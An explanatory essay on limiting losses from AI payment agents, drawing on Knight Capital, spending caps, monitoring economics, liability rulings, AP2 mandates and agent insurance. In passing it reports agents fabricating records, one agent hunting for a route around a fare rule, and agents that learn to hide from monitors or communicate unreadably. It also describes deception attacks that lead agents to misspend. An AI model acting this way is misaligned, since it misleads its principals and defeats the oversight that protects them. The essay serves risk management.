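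Knight had two chances to limit the damage. In the roughly 90 minutes before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to the program that sent orders. If the position grew steadily to its final $6.65 billion, it passed $2 million in less than a second. Stopping there would have cut the loss to about $140,000, assuming the loss was proportional to the position.

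The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset financial limit, has an implausible price or size, or looks like a duplicate. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

### What carries over to agents

The SEC noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its router with those entering it. An operator can apply the same idea to a refund agent by blocking any refund that would bring total refunds above what the customer paid. This check works however the agent reached its decision.

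Knight's position limits also ignored orders that the firm had sent but not yet completed. An agent could get past a similar limit by starting 50 payments of $900 before any appears in the account balance. A spending limit therefore has to count pending payments.

Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Knight could have put one gate between its router and the exchanges, but an agent may have a company card, a bank login and a cloud account. Each needs a limit, and one program has to add up the spending across all of them. Power Peg only repeated itself, but an agent blocked by a rule may look for another permitted route, as Claude Opus 4.5 did with the airline's fare rules. Engineers could reproduce Power Peg's fault exactly, while a language model may behave differently the next time it gets the same invoice.

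The market access rule applies to brokers and dealers. It doesn't require an ordinary company to put such a gate in front of an agent that pays its suppliers.

### An Australian framework

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) is a broader guide to such controls, which Australia's industry department commissioned from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. It traces each failure from the conditions that make it likely to the harm it causes. It separates controls that prevent a failure from those that limit the harm afterwards, and includes tests of whether the controls work. It also covers who could apply each control. A company can switch off its own agents, but it needs an agreement to stop a partner's, and on the open internet there may be nobody to make that agreement with.

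On cascades, they cite a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed plan was the best predictor of failure and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. They name three risk factors:

| Risk factor | How the error gets through | Proposed control | Limit of the control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agents hand over work in free text | The next agent fills gaps with assumptions | Fixed fields, such as amount and currency | A false amount can still be in the right format |
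| Agents share a model or prompt | They have the same blind spots | Different models | Different models still make some of the same mistakes |
| Nobody checks the result against the original request | Each agent does its own part of the wrong task | A final check of the whole task | The checker needs evidence of its own |

An example in the guide shows how fixed fields help. A contractor asks a chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in a sentence that gives no departure airport or cabin class. The agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. With a form, the agent would see that those two fields were empty and ask for the missing details.

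Some controls conflict with other things an operator wants. Agents coordinate better when they share more information, but a purchasing agent that explains its reasons may reveal its budget to a supplier. Agents might work faster using compressed messages that people can't read, and an agent trained to satisfy a monitor may learn to hide what the monitor looks for. Narrow permissions are safer but remove much of the flexibility that made an agent attractive.

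Reid and colleagues list controls without ranking them, and they give no measurement of how much harm most of them prevent. They also found that the companies they consulted rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, so much of the guide covers systems that few of those companies run yet.

### Limits on spending and values

A spending limit enforced outside the agent caps losses regardless of how the agent makes decisions. If a payment program allows $1,000 an hour and nobody checks for ten hours, the agent can lose at most about $10,000. But if the limit resets on the hour, an agent can spend $1,000 at 10:59 and another $1,000 at 11:01. Applying the limit to the previous 60 minutes instead prevents this.

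Some experimental evidence supports such limits, since caps held down the cost of Zhou and colleagues' overspending attacks. But a limit only caps the worst loss and doesn't make a loss less likely.

The program that enforces the limit must also read it at the moment of payment. In another of Reid and colleagues' examples, a manager lowers an agent's budget from $20,000 to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit, and the supplier then has a contract.

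Plausibility checks, which cover a different kind of error, would have caught Moonwell's $1.12 price. In one experiment, withholding results that failed a consistency check cut agents' wrong answers to 1.7%. But Knight already had a check that stopped orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market. It didn't apply to the 212 orders, which had arrived before the market opened, and it would have missed many of the trades anyway because their prices were reasonable, even though the number of trades was not. An operator needs to check totals as well as individual values.

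### Staged roll-out

Releasing a change to a small part of the business first should limit the damage if it goes wrong. Knight did this, adding its new code to a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the exchange's programme didn't open until 1 August, so before then the new code never ran on the orders that would have exposed the mistake.

A trial also has to be long enough to include rare cases. If a fault affects one invoice in 10,000, a trial on 1,000 invoices has less than a 10% chance of including it, and the operator would need about 30,000 invoices for a 95% chance. An error that affects every invoice shows up immediately if someone compares the results with a separate record. Staged roll-out therefore protects well against a wrong tax table but can easily miss a fault that affects only unusual credit notes. Nobody appears to have published measurements of how much staged roll-out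 reduces losses from billing agents.

### Delays and circuit breakers

A delay between an agent's decision and the payment gives a person time to cancel, which could have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens. But the delay helps only if someone checks the payment before it goes through. A delay can also hold up a repair, as Moonwell's five-day wait did.

Reid and colleagues also suggest delays to reduce swings in price and demand in markets with many agents. If every shopping agent moves to the cheapest seller at once, that seller may raise its price, and all the agents move again. Slowing each purchase gives sellers time to adjust.

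Circuit breakers have a longer record in stock markets, with mixed results. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US shares briefly lost about $1 trillion in value, an exchange's automatic system paused trading in a leading stock-index future for five seconds. The price steadied and soon began to recover. In January 2016, China introduced a system that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system that night, four days after it began. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt.

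Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the trigger secret so that agents can't exploit it. That might have reduced the rush in China, but secret triggers make it harder for honest businesses to plan. A company using a breaker on its own agent has an easier task because it doesn't have to tell the agent the limit.

For instance, a shop that normally gives about 100 independent refunds a day could halt its agent at 150. Random variation would almost never push refunds that high, and a runaway agent could issue at most 150 before it stopped. A product recall could also trigger the halt, so someone has to be available to restart the agent. Staff also need to know in advance when they may disconnect it. The SEC criticised Knight for having no such guidance, and Knight's programmers looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

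### Different models

A second model from another company should share fewer faults with the first, but their errors won't be independent. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

If two models each misread 5% of invoices and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of invoices and would give the same wrong answer on 0.15%. If the second model instead also misread 40% of the invoices the first one misread, they would give the same wrong answer on 1.2%. That is still much lower than a single model's 5% error rate, but eight times the figure for independent errors. The models would also disagree on nearly 7% of invoices, which a person would have to settle.

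Agents built on different models can still fail together by trusting the same record. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

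### Detecting failures as they happen

The Partnership on AI defines real-time failure detection as automated monitoring that follows an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flags anything unusual, and either stops the agent or calls a person. It recommends the most monitoring where the stakes are high, the action is hard to reverse, and the agent has a lot of freedom, such as a lasting memory or a free choice of tools. An agent that pays suppliers could meet all three conditions. The main evidence for the recommendation comes from older safety-critical industries, not from trials with billing agents.

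Because bad payments are rare, even a good detector raises many false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 payments are bad, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones produces 1,089 alerts, of which only 90 are real. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, point to computer security, where analysts already face thousands of alerts a day and 71% report burnout.

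One answer is to check in two stages. Anthropic cut the extra computation needed for screening its models' output from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more demanding one only on what the first check flags. In the payment example, a second check that keeps 95% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones would leave about 136 alerts, 63% of them real. But the system would then miss 14 or 15 bad payments instead of 10, because the second check would wrongly dismiss four or five of the real alerts.

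Monitoring also needs records, and Partnership on AI found in a later report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, that current software for building agents doesn't consistently produce them. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that monitoring is still worth the expense because fixed limits catch only failures that somebody predicted. Their argument is fair but applies less to payments, where a limit on the total amount works even if nobody predicted the cause of the failure.

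### What it costs to review payments

Many companies have a person approve every payment above a certain size. Let q be the share of payments that are wrong, d the share of wrong payments that a reviewer catches, and c the cost of a review. If a wrong payment loses its whole value, reviewing a payment of size A is worthwhile when

q × d × A > c.

With q = 0.2%, d = 80% and c = $8 (ten minutes of someone's time), the threshold is $8/(0.002 × 0.8), or $5,000. A company's agent might make 10,000 payments a month: 8,000 that average $300; 1,500 between $1,000 and $5,000 that average $2,500; and 500 larger ones that average $20,000.

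| Payments reviewed | Number | Cost of review | Losses prevented | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over $5,000 | 500 | $4,000 | $16,000 | $12,000 |
| Over $1,000 | 2,000 | $16,000 | $22,000 | $6,000 |
| All | 10,000 | $80,000 | $25,840 | −$54,160 |

Reviewing more payments can prevent less loss if the reviewer has to rush. With a threshold of $1,000, reviewing the 2,000 payments takes about 333 hours a month. If the company has one reviewer with 160 hours, each payment gets less than five minutes. If rushing lowers the share of errors caught from 80% to 50%, the reviews prevent $13,750 of losses, less than a careful review of the largest 500 payments would.

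Reid and colleagues call this oversight saturation and suggest limiting each reviewer's workload. They also recommend slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewer catches. A company needs that measurement to know its own d.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent. A $5,000 threshold would leave 9,500 payments a month unchecked, worth about $6 million, and an agent with the wrong tax table could get all of them wrong. Checking 100 of them at random costs $800 and has a better than 99% chance of finding a fault that affects 5% of payments. A company probably needs the threshold, the random sample, and a cap on total spending to limit losses if a fault appears between checks.

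### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

When these controls fail, someone has to bear the loss. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case of Jake Moffatt, who had asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. But the airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow claims after travel.

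Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, saying it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

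A small-claims tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts, but a company that puts an agent on its own website would find the reasoning hard to argue against. That reasoning is less helpful to a customer who knows the agent's answer is wrong. A shopper who forges board minutes to get free goods, as a journalist did in the *Wall Street Journal*'s test, would have a much weaker claim than Moffatt.

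In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination claim proceed against Workday, which supplies software that employers use to screen applications, on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling didn't find Workday liable, and employment law differs from contract law, but it suggests that a supplier can't always leave the liability with its customers.

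Reversing a bad deal can also create liability. After a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine in 2017, a program run by the trading firm B2C2 sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, and Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that this broke its contract with B2C2. The court judged B2C2's knowledge by what its programmer had known when writing the program. That test is hard to apply to a language model, which may set a price long after anyone wrote its instructions. An operator that wants the right to undo absurd trades should put it in the contract beforehand.

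### Cards and bank transfers

Card and bank rules mostly depend on whether the customer authorised a payment, which is hard to decide when the customer authorised an agent but not what it bought. US law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card use at $50. But if someone tells an agent to buy shoes and it buys a television, the card company could argue that the agent had apparent authority to use the card, so the cardholder might do better to return the television than to dispute the charge.

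US rules on debit cards and consumer bank transfers generally don't count a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or password to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. These rules predate AI agents. It isn't clear whether software counts as a "person" under them, but giving an agent a bank password is risky either way.

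Businesses have less protection. If a US bank acts in good faith and follows a reasonable security procedure agreed with a company, it can usually treat a payment order as the company's own. If an accounts agent uses the right credentials to pay the wrong supplier, the company would normally have to recover the money from that supplier.

### Payment protocols

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) tries to make authorisation clearer with signed records called mandates. If the user is present, they approve the final basket and price. If not, they sign their limits in advance, and the agent later signs a purchase that must stay within them. The merchant also signs the basket, and both the purchase and payment mandates contain a digital fingerprint of it, so the check fails if anyone moves the payment to a different basket.

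The signatures protect a purchase only after the agent has chosen it. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the product listings, messages and tool results that shape the choice aren't signed. A user might allow up to $150 for running shoes, and a misleading listing might lead the agent to buy a poor pair for $149. The limit would cap the loss at $150, but every signature would be valid, and the record could even make the purchase harder to dispute because it shows that the user agreed to the limits.

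Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. No complete public system existed, so they built one and used it to demonstrate attacks covering all eight, along with defences.

Some weaknesses lie in the commerce protocols rather than in the agent's judgement. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) examines AP2 and two other systems for commerce between agents. Antipov (2026), in *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда* ("Your AI agent may send money to the wrong place"), reports that the study found 33 flaws, many in routine tasks such as checking who should receive a payment. Attacks on these flaws worked whichever model the agent used.

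The choice of model mattered for attacks that tried to deceive the agent. Across 1,440 trials, GPT-4o-mini followed the malicious instructions every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. A company that buys a better model may therefore be much harder to trick but just as exposed to faults in the payment software. In the study's own tests, an added layer of checks reduced the success rate to zero for four of the five types of software attack.

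### Insuring an agent's work

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a financial guarantee for agents' transactions, called the Agentic Risk Standard. For a job such as writing a report, a third party holds the customer's fee in escrow until someone confirms that the work is acceptable. Escrow isn't enough if the agent has to handle the customer's money first, so an underwriter, which works like an insurer, can promise to repay losses in exchange for a premium. The underwriter may also require the agent's provider to put up collateral.

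In their example, Andy, a customer, wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The agent's fee is $2, the premium is 20 cents and the provider puts up $1 of collateral. If the agent loses the whole $10 and the collateral goes towards repaying Andy, the underwriter pays the other $9. The premium covers the underwriter's expected losses only if the agent fails at most about 2.2% of the time (0.20/9). Few people would pay $2.20 to exchange $10, but the same method could apply to larger sums.

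Companies can be made to repay victims, as Air Canada was, so *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) overstates the problem when it presents the proposal as an answer to a world in which nobody has to. The better argument for a guarantee is speed, since a customer could get a payout agreed in advance instead of arguing for months about who was at fault. Some of the people who wrote the proposal work for companies that build payment systems for agents, so they would benefit if it were widely adopted.

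The scheme depends on someone noticing that a job has failed. An evaluator compares the result with the contract before the fee or any compensation is paid. A silent failure that the agent's own check missed could get past the evaluator just as easily. The underwriter also needs a reliable failure rate to set a premium, and Lichtenberg reports that the researchers regard pricing the risk as the real bottleneck.

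Common-mode errors are harder to insure. An insurer that covers 10,000 agents, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10,000, expects $1 million of claims a year and might charge $1.2 million in premiums. If the losses are independent, claims will exceed premiums in only about one year in 40. But if most of the agents run on the same model and a faulty update causes 20% of them to fail, the claims come to $20 million. The insurer could hold more capital, limit how many customers use any one model, or exclude losses from a shared fault. An exclusion would keep premiums low but leave customers uninsured against the errors most likely to hit all of them at once.
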